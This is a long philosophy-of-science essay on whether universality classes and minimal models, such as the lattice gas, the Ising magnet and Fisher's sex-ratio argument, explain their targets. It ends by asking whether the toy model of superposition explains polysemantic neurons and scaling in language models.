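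The exact collision rules matter less. *Construction of Molecular Dynamics Like Cellular Automata Models* reports that the large-scale equations have the same overall form in every version of the rules. The viscosity does depend on the rules, so modellers have to work it out separately for each version.

The grid model does not match real fluids exactly. Eddies in a river drift at the speed of the water, but on the grid they drift more slowly than the particles' average speed, at 40 per cent of it when the grid is one-sixth full. According to *Correlations and Renormalization in Lattice Gases*, this is not surprising, because the grid provides a special state of rest, which a real fluid does not have. Modellers can correct for the difference by rescaling the velocity if the density is nearly uniform.

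Boghosian describes the aim as inventing particles whose large-scale behaviour is in the same universality class as the fluid's. The evidence for membership is a derivation of the fluid equations from the quantities conserved in collisions and the symmetry of the grid. Critical exponents play no part, since water flowing through a pipe is far from its critical point.

### Does the system have to be infinite?

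Physicists who use renormalisation usually assume infinitely many particles and infinitely many steps. Strictly speaking, a finite Ising magnet has no phase transition. Its average properties come from finite sums of terms such as e^(2K), which vary smoothly with temperature, so the properties vary smoothly too, even at T_c.

Robert Batterman and Margaret Morrison conclude that the infinite limit is essential to the explanation. Rice agrees, and thinks scientists have to misdescribe a difference-maker in this case. In his view, phase transitions occur because a symmetry breaks, and physicists can represent this only by assuming a system that could not exist.

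John Norton and Jeremy Butterfield think large finite systems are enough. Norton distinguishes the limit of a property from the property of an infinite system. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, which approaches zero as the radius r grows, but there is no infinite sphere for which the ratio is zero. Similarly, the properties of larger and larger magnets approach a limit, and physicists can use that limit to approximate a real magnet without describing an infinite one. Butterfield argues that the behaviour in question appears before the limit.

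The sizes involved support Norton and Butterfield. In a finite magnet, the transition becomes gradual only when the correlation length reaches the size of the magnet. For a one-axis magnet a centimetre across, with about 33 million atoms along each side, this happens only when the temperature is within roughly one part in a trillion of its critical value, since ν is about 0.63 in three dimensions. That is far too close to measure. The number of steps doesn't have to be infinite either. After 25 halvings only one block is left, but by then an irrelevant deviation that halves at each step has shrunk by a factor of 33 million.

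Batterman and Morrison are right that no finite system has a phase transition if the definition requires a mathematical singularity. But physicists observe a very steep change in a finite sample. Assuming an infinite magnet to explain this change is harmless by Elgin and Sober's test, because correcting the assumption would barely alter the prediction.

Some finite systems are too small for their universality class to describe them well. Suppose a Cauchy walker shortens any step of more than 1,000 metres to 1,000. The variance is now finite, so the walk belongs to the bell-curve class. But 94 per cent of 100-step walks include no step that long, so the change doesn't affect them. Under the bell curve, half of the walkers would be within about 240 metres of the start after 100 steps, but half are actually within about 100 metres.

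### The strict sense and the looser one

Rodriguez points out that "universality" became a technical term only in the early 1970s. Physicists have since extended it to other phenomena, such as percolation, where they found a similar lack of scale and could apply the same mathematics. Batterman uses the word much more broadly. One of his examples is that pendulums made of different materials all have periods proportional to the square root of their length. Rodriguez objects that a notion this broad cannot show what was new about the explanation of critical exponents.

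Rice's notion is also broad, since it requires only that systems behave similarly at large scales and that this behaviour is mostly independent of their details. A class can contain just one target and one model, and the modeller's goals determine which class is needed to justify a model.

One of Rice's examples is the ponds that form on melting Arctic sea ice. Hohenegger and colleagues compared the ponds' areas with their perimeters. Among small ponds, quadrupling the area doubles the perimeter, as it does for circles. Above about 100 square metres, the ponds' edges become so winding that quadrupling the area nearly quadruples the perimeter. The pattern held across hundreds of thousands of observed and modelled ponds. Rice concludes that the ponds are in the same universality class as other physical systems, and that this justified applying mathematics from the study of phase transitions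 and composite materials.

This conclusion goes beyond the evidence Rice describes if "universality class" is meant in the strict sense. He reports no critical exponents that the ponds share with another system, and the mathematician Kenneth Golden, whom he quotes, says only that it is natural to ask whether the ponds have universal characteristics. The ponds also change at a particular size, 100 square metres, whereas a system at its critical point has no characteristic size. They may well belong to a strict universality class, but showing this would require a comparison of exponents or a renormalisation argument.

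In the looser sense the ponds qualify easily, but then it is less clear what their membership justifies. If a model and its target belong to the same class simply because they behave alike, their membership can't be a reason to believe they behave alike, since that has to be established first. Rice could reply that a match in observed behaviour is evidence of a match in unobserved behaviour. That is often true, but it requires some reason to think the two kinds of behaviour go together.

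Strict membership provides such a reason because there can be evidence for it besides the behaviour it predicts. If physicists know that a new alloy is three-dimensional and has short-range forces and a one-component order parameter, they can predict the β of a continuous transition before anyone measures it. Similarly, the class of the random walkers depends on the variance and independence of their steps, and that of the lattice gas on its conservation laws and symmetry. Pendulums are not a universality class in the strict sense, but physicists can use Newton's laws in much the same way to work out which features of a pendulum affect its period.

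A looser claim of universality can therefore justify a model if it comes with an account of which features determine the behaviour and a way to check whether the target has them. Schelling's checkerboard partly meets this requirement, because researchers have learned something about which rule changes matter on a board by comparing 54 versions. To place Chicago in one of the three classes of rules, they would have to find out which rules its residents come closest to following. They would also have to show that adding banks and landlords to the model would not change the city's class.

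## Does universality explain, or do shared features do the work?

Placing Chicago in a class would give people a reason to trust a model of it. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice make the further claim that belonging to a class explains something. They argue that some models explain because scientists can show why the differences between the model and its target do not matter.

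Batterman and Rice argue against "common features accounts", on which a model explains because it accurately represents features that it shares with its target. This broad category includes Craver's mechanisms, Strevens's and Woodward's causes, and accounts on which a model's mathematics has to mirror some structure in the world. Batterman and Rice ask how accurate a model must be to explain, and what makes it explanatory. Common features accounts give both questions the same answer, because on these accounts a model explains by being accurate in the required way. Batterman and Rice think the answers differ for minimal models, which are deliberate caricatures containing only the essentials. Such a model may need a little accuracy, but it explains because of a story about why large classes of details are irrelevant.

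Their main case is the lattice gas, whose particles hop around a hexagonal grid. When it flows slowly along a channel, it is fastest in the middle and still at the walls. Its speed in between follows a parabola, so halfway from the middle to a wall it is three-quarters of the maximum. Water, air and glycerine do the same. These fluids and the grid share locality (particles affect only their neighbours), conservation (of the number of particles and their momentum) and symmetry (no preferred direction). Batterman and Rice think that citing these features leaves three questions open:

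- Why are these features necessary for the behaviour?
- Why are the remaining details irrelevant to it?
- Why do such different systems have these features in common?

Batterman and Rice answer with renormalisation, which removes the irrelevant details and leaves the relevant features. They say an explanation of why the systems share these features comes as a by-product.

### Sons, daughters and grandchildren

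Their other case is R. A. Fisher's 1930 argument for why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose 40 males and 60 females have 240 young between them. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average 6 young each and the females only 4. A parent of five sons can therefore expect 30 grandchildren, and a parent of five daughters only 20.

| Breeding adults | Young per male | Young per female | Grandchildren through five sons | Grandchildren through five daughters |
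|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 males, 60 females | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| 50 males, 50 females | 4.8 | 4.8 | 24 | 24 |
| 60 males, 40 females | 4 | 6 | 20 | 30 |

While males are scarce, any inherited tendency to have sons spreads, which makes males less scarce. The advantage of having sons disappears when the sexes are equal in number and reverses if males outnumber females.

The average number of young per male does not depend on how the males divide up the matings. If 5 of the 50 males father all 240 young, they have 48 each and the other 45 have none, but the average is still 4.8. So a parent that cannot tell which kind of son it will have does equally well with sons and daughters.

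The argument does depend on what sons and daughters cost to raise. Batterman and Rice call the relevant feature "linear substitution cost", which Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, spells out as sons and daughters costing the same on average. Suppose instead that a son costs twice as much as a daughter. The stable mix is then one male to two females. If 40 males and 80 females have 240 young, males average 6 and females 3, so a parent who can afford either three sons or six daughters gets 18 grandchildren either way. In general, if a son costs C_M and a daughter C_F, the stable share of males is

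C_F/(C_M + C_F).

(The formula that Povich takes from Batterman and Rice has C_M on top, which gives the share of females.)

As Povich points out, Batterman and Rice do not say what plays the part of renormalisation here. The best candidate is the arithmetic, in which the total number of young and the distribution of matings drop out because each of the young has exactly one father and one mother. This shows that those details are irrelevant, but it involves no repeated averaging or rescaling. The equal ratio is a fixed point only in a different sense, because a population moves towards it over generations, whereas renormalisation moves from a detailed description of a system to a coarser one.

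The argument also requires sons to compete for mates throughout the population, which equal investment in each son and daughter does not guarantee. W. D. Hamilton, whose summary of Fisher's argument Povich uses, described parasitic wasps whose young mate with their siblings before the daughters fly off. If a mother lays 20 eggs in a host that no other wasp has used, she will have the most grandchildren from one son and 19 daughters, because one son can fertilise all of his sisters. This ratio is far from equal, even though she may invest the same amount in each son and daughter. The mating system is therefore irrelevant only within limits, and we can use the arithmetic to find them.

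### One rainbow and every rainbow

Whether a universality class explains anything depends on what we want to explain. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, illustrates this with rainbows. Someone might ask why a particular rainbow has its pattern, or why rainbows have the same pattern although the raindrops differ from one shower to the next. According to Batterman, even explaining every individual rainbow's pattern would arguably not explain why rainbows share it.

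The geometry of a raindrop supports him. A ray of sunlight enters the drop, reflects off the back and leaves at an angle that, for a round drop, depends on how strongly water bends light and how far from the centre the ray struck, as a fraction of the drop's radius. The radius itself cancels. For red light, the outgoing rays crowd together at about 42 degrees from the point opposite the sun, whether the drops are half a millimetre or one millimetre across. Calculating the angle separately for a thousand drop sizes would give 42 degrees each time, but wouldn't show why the next size should give the same. The general calculation can explain both the angle of a single rainbow and why that angle is the same for drops of different sizes.

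Rodriguez separates the same two things to explain about critical exponents. To explain why xenon's β is about 0.33, a physicist can point out that xenon is three-dimensional and has a one-component order parameter, and that all such systems have this exponent. If that generalisation merely summarises measurements, the explanation resembles deducing that a bird is black because it is a raven. Renormalisation improves on this by showing what the exponent depends on. It also explains why all systems of the same kind must share their exponents, which the simple deduction assumes.

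Universality is therefore the fact physicists set out to explain, so it cannot also be the explanation. When a physicist says that xenon has its exponent because of its universality class, "class" is shorthand for the number of dimensions, the symmetry and the range of the forces, together with a derivation showing that nothing else affects the exponent.

### Does water explain the lattice gas?

In *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, Lange (2015) raises three objections to Batterman and Rice. One is that if the lattice gas explains how water flows because both belong to the same class, then water should also explain how the lattice gas flows. But scientists do not explain a simple model's behaviour by that of a messy real system. Engineers do use wind tunnels to learn about equations they cannot solve, but nobody would say that the air in the tunnel explains the equations.

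McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain, which is a pattern found in many different systems rather than the behaviour of one target. The explanation comes from the renormalisation argument, which covers both the lattice gas and the flow of water in a particular pipe. It makes no sense to ask which of these two has priority, because the lattice gas is not the explanation and the flow of water is not the explanandum.

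The reply preserves the explanation of patterns but makes a large concession, since McKenna says that in these explanations the minimal model in no sense explains the target system. Rice, however, wants distorted models to explain particular targets, such as the eiders of the Belcher Islands. McKenna also allows that people can apply the explanation of a pattern to a particular system. When they do, the water's conservation and symmetry explain how it flows, in the same way that the grid's conservation and symmetry explain how the lattice gas flows. Neither system explains the other, just as neither of two identical pendulums explains the other.

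Lange's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a model explains its target because they belong to the same class. The model's role is more modest. It is the member of the class that people can work out most easily. Rice sometimes seems to accept this. D'Alessandro (2022), reviewing Rice's *Leveraging Distortions*, quotes him as saying that looking at the lattice gas alone does not answer the explanatory questions. Scientists have to combine it with mathematical techniques that show most features of real, possible and model fluids to be irrelevant.

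### How far back does an explanation have to go?

Lange also objects to the demand that an explanation answer the three questions. If a symmetry explains how a fluid flows, the explanation is not incomplete just because someone can ask why the fluid has that symmetry. Povich, who arrived at this objection independently, adds that the demand could lead to a regress. Almost everything that explains something also needs an explanation, so Batterman and Rice would have to justify ending the chain of explanations where they do.

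McKenna thinks this objection also mistakes what needs explaining. Without answers to the three questions, people could see that the grid and the water flow alike, but could not tell whether this was a coincidence or how far to trust it in engineering. The three questions therefore have to be answered before anyone can use the model to explain a real system.

McKenna is right about some of what people need to know. Engineers who rely on the lattice gas need to know that the details of water molecules make no difference and that water has no preferred direction, since some liquids do have one. Povich's example is liquid crystals, whose molecules are often rod-shaped and tend to line up, so the ordinary fluid equations do not describe them accurately. But engineers do not need to know why water has no preferred direction. Nor is there a single reason why water and the lattice gas are alike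 in this respect. Water molecules tumble about and point every way, while the lattice gas has its symmetry because its inventors chose a grid of hexagons.

Povich draws an analogy with rolling. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical, and citing their shape doesn't require first explaining why they are all round or why their colour makes no difference. He argues that renormalisation likewise shows only that details are irrelevant, not why. People can know that something is irrelevant without knowing why, as with the cerebellum, which appears to be irrelevant to consciousness despite having more neurons than the cerebral cortex.

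However, Povich concedes that the distinction is blurry for the lattice gas, and it becomes blurry for rolling balls as well once someone does the calculation. A solid ball on a slope of angle θ accelerates at

(5/7)g sin θ.

The ball's mass and radius cancel, the mass for the same reason as in the pendulum formula, so the derivation shows why mass is irrelevant. A marble and a solid bowling ball each take about 1.8 seconds to roll two metres down a 10-degree slope. A thin hollow ball takes 2.0 seconds, so explaining the time taken, and not just the fact that the ball rolls, requires more than roundness.

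Renormalisation is more like this calculation than like the discovery about the cerebellum. Some details of a magnet are irrelevant because each step of averaging shrinks their effect by a definite factor. Batterman and Rice are therefore right that a good explanation of a pattern shows why the details don't matter, though Lange and Povich are right that it need not show why the systems share the features that do.

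### Is a shared pattern a shared feature?

Lange's remaining objection is that Batterman and Rice's account turns into a common features account after all, because every system in a class shares the feature of flowing to the same fixed point under renormalisation. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, also argues against Batterman that renormalisation explanations work by identifying what very different systems have in common.

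McKenna replies that an account can mention a common feature without being a common features account, and does not claim here that Lange has mistaken the explanandum. Batterman and Rice defined common features accounts as those that give the same answer to how accurate a model must be and what makes it explanatory. A shared fixed point may help to show what makes a model explanatory, but it does not show how accurate the model must be.

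This point about the definition is correct, but it preserves little more than the label. Whether a magnet flows to a particular fixed point depends on its number of dimensions, its symmetry and the range of its forces. The model and the magnet must share these ordinary features, which determine how accurate the model must be. A two-dimensional Ising model has a β of 1/8, so it cannot explain the 0.33 of a three-dimensional uniaxial magnet, however well physicists understand the model's fixed point.

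Povich accepts the common features approach but broadens what counts as a feature. He argues that a model explains a phenomenon by accurately representing what it depends on, whether or not the dependence is causal. He suggests that the resources needed to raise sons and daughters may well be a cause of the sex ratio. If someone injected all the males in a population, over many generations, with a substance that raised their metabolism, sons would take more resources to raise. If a son then took one and a half times the resources of a daughter, the formula above gives 40 per cent males. The flow of a liquid crystal also depends on the shape of its molecules, but Povich doubts that this dependence is causal, because the molecules are parts of the liquid. He treats renormalisation as a method for finding which features matter, and denies that it provides a separate kind of explanation.

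Povich says that explanation runs one way because the underlying dependence does. This is plausible, but it does not tell anyone how to find which way the dependence runs in cases without causes.

Povich's claim that the lattice gas accurately represents the symmetry of a fluid also needs some qualification. Water at rest looks the same after a turn through any angle, whereas the hexagonal grid looks the same only after turns of multiples of 60 degrees. This difference does not affect the sums of fourth powers of cosines in the equations for slow flow. It does affect the sum of sixth powers, which is 2.06 for a flow along a grid line and 1.69 for one halfway between two grid lines, but that sum does not appear in the equations. The grid and water therefore share only the weaker property of being symmetrical enough for these equations to hold, which is still a shared feature but a more abstract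 one than he suggests.

Much the same is true of the patterns of counterfactual dependence that Rice has emphasised in later work, which he thinks can hold for very different reasons in the model and the target. Rodriguez's discussion of oscillators provides a good test, because very different oscillators can obey the same equation. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k has the period

T = 2π√(m/k),

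and a circuit made of a coil with inductance L and a capacitor with capacitance C has the period

T = 2π√(LC).

Quadrupling the mass doubles the period of the weight, and quadrupling the inductance doubles the period of the circuit. The first effect involves inertia and the second magnetism. But in both systems, something opposes a displacement, of the weight or of electric charge, in proportion to its size, and something else resists changes in how fast the displacement varies.

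A shared counterfactual pattern is therefore a shared feature, and Rice's account is a common features account in Povich's sense. Povich lists an earlier account of Rice's among those closest to his own. Accuracy still matters, because a model that got the pattern wrong would not explain the real system. Rice can still defend the claim that a model may get the pattern right even if nobody can point to a separate part of it that is accurate.

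The different reasons matter outside the tested range. A spring stretched too far stops pulling back in proportion to the stretch, while a capacitor at too high a voltage lets a spark through. Knowing when the spring will fail does not help predict when the capacitor will.

### When membership rests on matching behaviour

Rice's *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines a universality class as a set of systems that will display similar behaviours despite perhaps drastic differences in their physical features. If that is all that membership means, it can neither explain the behaviour nor justify expecting it. Saying that water flows like the lattice gas because they are in the same class would be circular, since their similar behaviour is what puts them in the same class.

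Melt ponds on Arctic sea ice are an example. According to D'Alessandro's summary of Rice's argument, ponds of about 100 square metres are unstable because they are in transition between simple and winding shapes, and systems in their universality class tend to move away from this transition. But the evidence that the ponds belong to the class is largely that their shapes change at about this size, so their membership adds little to the observation it is supposed to explain.

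Matching behaviour can still be evidence of membership if the class is defined in some other way, but it can mislead. Batterman reproduces measurements and estimates of β from 1971, which are 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, 0.359 for superfluid helium and 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising model. Because these agree within experimental error, he puts them all in one class. Rodriguez assigns superfluid helium to a different class from ordinary fluids, and the theory supports him, because helium's order parameter has two components and that of ordinary fluids has one. Carbon dioxide belongs in the same class as the Ising model, even though its β value here is much closer to helium's.

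Batterman's official definition requires more than similar exponents. Following the physicist Leo Kadanoff, he imagines a quantity λ that gradually changes one system into another. For example, each spin in a magnet might interact only with its nearest neighbours when λ is 0, and equally strongly with its nearest and next-nearest neighbours when λ is 1. The two magnets are in the same class if the behaviour near the critical point keeps the same form for every λ from 0 to 1. The definition therefore also covers all the magnets in between, most of which nobody has made. It still only describes how magnets behave, so Batterman treats this stability as something that renormalisation has to explain, along with why the classes depend on symmetry and dimension.

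An independent derivation removes the circularity if people can check, without observing the behaviour being explained, that the target has the features the derivation assumes. Fisher's argument meets this condition. Before counting any males, a biologist can find out how much food and care sons and daughters need and whether brothers compete mainly with one another. The biologist can then derive a sex ratio from these findings, and the count could prove it wrong.

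Independent derivations also help with D'Alessandro's question about the sense in which the lattice gas is a more complete explanation than Schelling's checkerboard. Rice treats the lattice gas as explanatory, but says the checkerboard is far from a complete explanation of how any real city became segregated, partly because grasping a single counterfactual is "woefully inadequate" for this. D'Alessandro replies that the lattice gas also leaves out many features of real fluids, and a textbook has a section on its defects, or "lattice gas diseases". He also asks why a partial explanation should not count as an explanation. Rice's complaint about a single counterfactual is unfair to Schelling, since the checkerboard shows how segregation varies with the residents' thresholds and the relative sizes of the groups.

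A better reason for treating the two models differently is that physicists can derive slow flow from features found independently in water, while nobody has derived segregation from features found independently in Chicago. Rice could give this reason, but it depends on accurate claims about what water and the grid have in common, so it would bring him closer to the accounts he and Batterman set out to replace.

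D'Alessandro's other main complaint is that Rice rarely quotes scientists on whether the models in his examples explain anything. Rice relies on his own judgement and that of other philosophers, and defenders of the standard view presumably judge the same cases differently. Asking physicists would be useful only if the questions separated the two things to be explained, since a physicist could easily agree that the lattice gas helps to explain why so many fluids flow alike but deny that it explains the flow of water through a particular pipe.

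## Does the toy model of superposition explain large language models?

With neural networks, too, it matters whether we want to explain why one unit in one language model becomes active both for legal phrases and for Korean names, or why units in so many networks respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such units polysemantic neurons. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Polysemantic neurons are an obstacle to this because their activation doesn't show which of the things they respond to is present.

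In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), mainly at the AI company Anthropic, built the best-known toy model of how such neurons could arise. They assume that a network represents features, which are properties of the input such as being written in French, as directions in the space of a layer's activations. In a layer of two units, a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 2 would add 1.2 to one unit's activation and 1.6 to the other's. A layer of m units has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading off one feature also picks up traces of others, known as interference. Superposition means storing more features than the layer has dimensions, with interference as a result.

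### Squeezing a list through a bottleneck

The input to the toy model is a list x of n numbers, one for each invented feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W to compress it into m numbers, and then tries to restore the original list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared differences between x and x′. These differences can be weighted more heavily for some features than for others.

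In one experiment, the network had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, it stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. At a sparsity of 80 per cent, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

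### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose two equally important features, x₁ and x₂, must both be encoded in a single number h. Each is active with probability p and, when active, takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The network could use h for x₁ alone and always guess the mean of x₂, which is p/2. It then makes no error on x₁, and its average squared error on x₂ is the variance of x₂. Since the average of x₂² is p/3, this cost is

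p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, the network could store both features in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂ and no bias, and restore them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and both outputs are right. If x₂ is 0.5 instead, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, each of them 0.5 too low. Errors occur only when both features are active, which has a probability of p², and each error then equals the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, so the total cost is

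p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

Storing both is cheaper when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of storing one | Cost of storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

For rare features, the loss from ignoring one is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from two colliding is proportional to p². *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same comparison to show that a network with many rare, independent features always does better by storing at least one more feature than it has dimensions.

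The ReLU is essential because it removes the interference whenever only one feature is active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that a linear readout of two features stored in this way recovers at most half of the variance of each, however rare the features are.

This calculation compares two particular solutions, and neither is necessarily the best possible. For example, adding a bias of 0.1 to both outputs lowers the loss from storing both features at p = 4/7 from 0.109 to 0.096, so with biases the switch comes at a higher p. Elhage and colleagues similarly compared fixed solutions, and also trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. They found an abrupt change between ignoring a feature and storing it in superposition with both methods.

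### Pentagons and other arrangements

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the trained networks arranged the features in regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. If all the directions have length 1, this fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. Three directions 120 degrees apart have squared overlaps of 1/4, so each feature occupies 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 of a dimension. The measured fractions clustered at 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (an opposite pair), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted). Opposite pairs were common over a wide range of sparsity.

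Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to their toy model. Later work by Guo and colleagues gives some support to this caution. They trained networks with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the width m. They could predict roughly how many features the networks stored, and how large the errors were, from a calculation that uses the average overlap between directions and ignores their exact arrangement. So the pentagons do not seem to affect how well a large toy network performs.

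### The pattern and its distortions

The toy model provides a pattern of counterfactual dependence. If all the features were active less often, a layer of the same width would store more of them, in overlapping directions. A wider layer would also store more features, until it had room for all of them. Widening it further would reduce the interference between them. The total number of features makes little difference to how many the network stores, as long as that total is much larger than the layer's width.

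Making all the features rarer favours superposition, but making only one of them rarer can lead the network to leave it out. Elhage and colleagues took a network that stored five equally common features as a pentagon and made one feature rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out and stored the other four as two opposite pairs.

The model misdescribes a language model in at least four ways:

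- Its features occur independently, whereas in real text a mention of a hospital makes a mention of a nurse more likely.
- It only stores its input and copies it out again, whereas the layers of a language model compute new features from old ones.
- It contains no language. Its inputs are random numbers, and its errors are squared differences, not bad predictions of the next word.
- Its features come from a list that the researchers wrote, and nobody has such a list for English.

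Elhage and colleagues partly corrected the first of these. Their experiments showed that correlation between features changes both how the network arranges them and whether it stores them separately. They trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where all the features in a set were active at the same times. The network stored the features within each set almost at right angles, so the overlaps were mainly between the sets. In another experiment, a network had only two dimensions for six features, which came in three pairs that were active at the same times. When the features were active less than about 5 per cent of the time, the network stored all six separately. As the features became active more often, it merged the pairs one by one, and by about 25 per cent it stored only three combined features.

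The toy model's lack of computation may matter more. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of its inputs, and found that it could do so in superposition. But theoretical work by Adler and Shavit (2024), which Shi and colleagues review, suggests that computing with features takes a much wider network than storing them. If only a few features are active at a time, the width needed to store them grows with the logarithm of their number, so going from a thousand features to a million roughly doubles it. For networks of fixed depth that must be able to compute any of a large family of simple logical functions, the lower bound on the width grows about 45-fold over the same range, though a single specialised function can need less. An estimate of how many features a layer can compute with could therefore be badly wrong if it is based on a toy model that only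 stores them.

### Does the loss fall with width as predicted?

Researchers have tested the dependence on width in real language models more than the dependence on sparsity. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, tends to fall smoothly as models grow. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a version of the toy model to explain this. They trained toy networks with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency, and controlled the amount of superposition by adding a term to the training that either shrank the lengths of the feature directions or pushed them towards 1.

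When superposition was strong, the loss was inversely proportional to the width, m, for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because the average squared overlap between random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the average squared interference. When superposition was weak, the loss came mostly from features the network left out, so it depended on how common those features were. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α, where rank 1 is the most common, this part of the loss falls as 1/m^(α − 1).

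Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four collections of text. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature, and took its direction to be its row in the final matrix, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. These models have tens of thousands of tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, and none of the rows is zero, so many directions have to overlap. The average squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line.

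They then fitted the losses with the formula

L = C/m^a + L₀,

where C and the exponent a are the same for all the models, and L₀ is a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would thus cut the part of the loss that depends on model size to about 53 per cent, close to the predicted 50. Token frequencies in these texts have an α of about 1, so the formula for weak superposition predicts an exponent near zero, and the result counts clearly against that version of the toy model.

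This fit measures the dependence on width and does not test the dependence on sparsity. In the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained, changing the average number of active features changed the coefficient C but not the exponent. Language models with much denser features could therefore have given the same exponent of 0.91.

Even for width, the evidence is not very specific. Wider models are usually deeper too, and in these families the number of parameters grew with about the 2.5th power of the width, rather than roughly the square, as it would at a fixed depth. Liu and colleagues accept that depth probably contributes to the fall in loss. They also mention another toy model that predicts a loss inversely proportional to width for a different reason: many parameters do the same job, and their independent errors average out. They think this model applies mainly to networks with more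 parameters than they need. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the final matrix but do not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) try to separate the effects of width and depth on the loss. Their formula has terms proportional to 1/width and 1/depth, plus a term for training time, and they report that it fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models well. They set the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients, although they say that earlier fits with free exponents also worked. The Pythia models cover a narrow range of sizes, and in a third family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so nobody can separate the two effects there. Sparsity would affect the coefficient of the width term, but Liu and Gore fitted this coefficient to the losses rather than predicting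 it from the text.

It would be hard to predict at present, because the toy models themselves give different answers about it. Liu and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to the average number of active features E. Guo and colleagues find this only in layers below a critical width, which is roughly

m* ∼ E ln(n/E),

up to a constant factor. In much wider layers, they find that the loss grows almost with the square of E. With 10,000 features, going from 50 active features to 100 would double the loss in a narrow layer but multiply it by about 3.5 in a wide one. Liu and colleagues used features of unequal frequency and controlled the superposition, while Guo and colleagues used equally common features for this result and let training settle how many to store. The results may therefore be compatible, but a modeller would have to know which setting resembles a language model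 before using either.

Guo and colleagues cite a language-model experiment by Sarkar and Deka (2026) rather than running their own. Sarkar and Deka trained narrow "student" networks to imitate a language model and found that students narrower than a critical width could not reduce their loss below a certain floor. Guo and colleagues report that this critical width follows the same formula, so the experiment bears indirectly on sparsity through E. But as they describe it, the experiment varied the students' width, not how often features occur in the text.

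*Sparse Transformer* (2026) replaces the toy model's invented features with learned ones. The teacher is a layer of 8,192 neurons, trained on natural language, in which only the most active neurons pass on their activations. A student layer with 1,024 neurons and no such restriction learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs over 50,000 training steps, with a normalised squared error of 0.078. A layer an eighth as wide can therefore produce nearly the same outputs, as the superposition hypothesis requires. But the low error alone does not show how the student arranges the features, and this comparison changes the number of neurons, not the sparsity of the features.

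### Looking for features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to find a language model's features before they can test it for superposition. They most often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of one layer of the language model. It converts each set of activations into a longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero, and is trained to rebuild the activations from the rest, using a separate direction for each latent. Researchers read the passages on which a latent is active and try to work out what it represents. This is the reverse of the toy model, which starts from known features and compresses them into activations.

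According to Guo and colleagues, sparse autoencoders and related methods have extracted millions of feature directions from language models. Shi and colleagues say the results have been useful in particular settings for detecting concepts and steering a model's output.

But the number of directions is weak evidence of superposition, because researchers choose how many latents an autoencoder has. If it has four times as many latents as the layer has dimensions and uses most of them, it will return more directions than dimensions, whether or not the language model has that many features. Training also forces the latents to be rarely active, so their rarity is not an independent measure of how sparse the features are.

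Shi and colleagues report two further problems. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) constrained autoencoders so that their directions hardly moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a high score does not show that an autoencoder has found the features the language model uses. An autoencoder can also split one of those features into several latents and still score well.

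An autoencoder can also rebuild the activations accurately without finding the true features. If two features always occurred together in the same proportion, the activations would look the same as if there were only one. Theoretical work that Shi and colleagues cite finds that, in the cases it covers, autoencoders recover the true features only if these are extremely sparse. Success would then depend on sparsity, which is also what explains superposition in the toy model.

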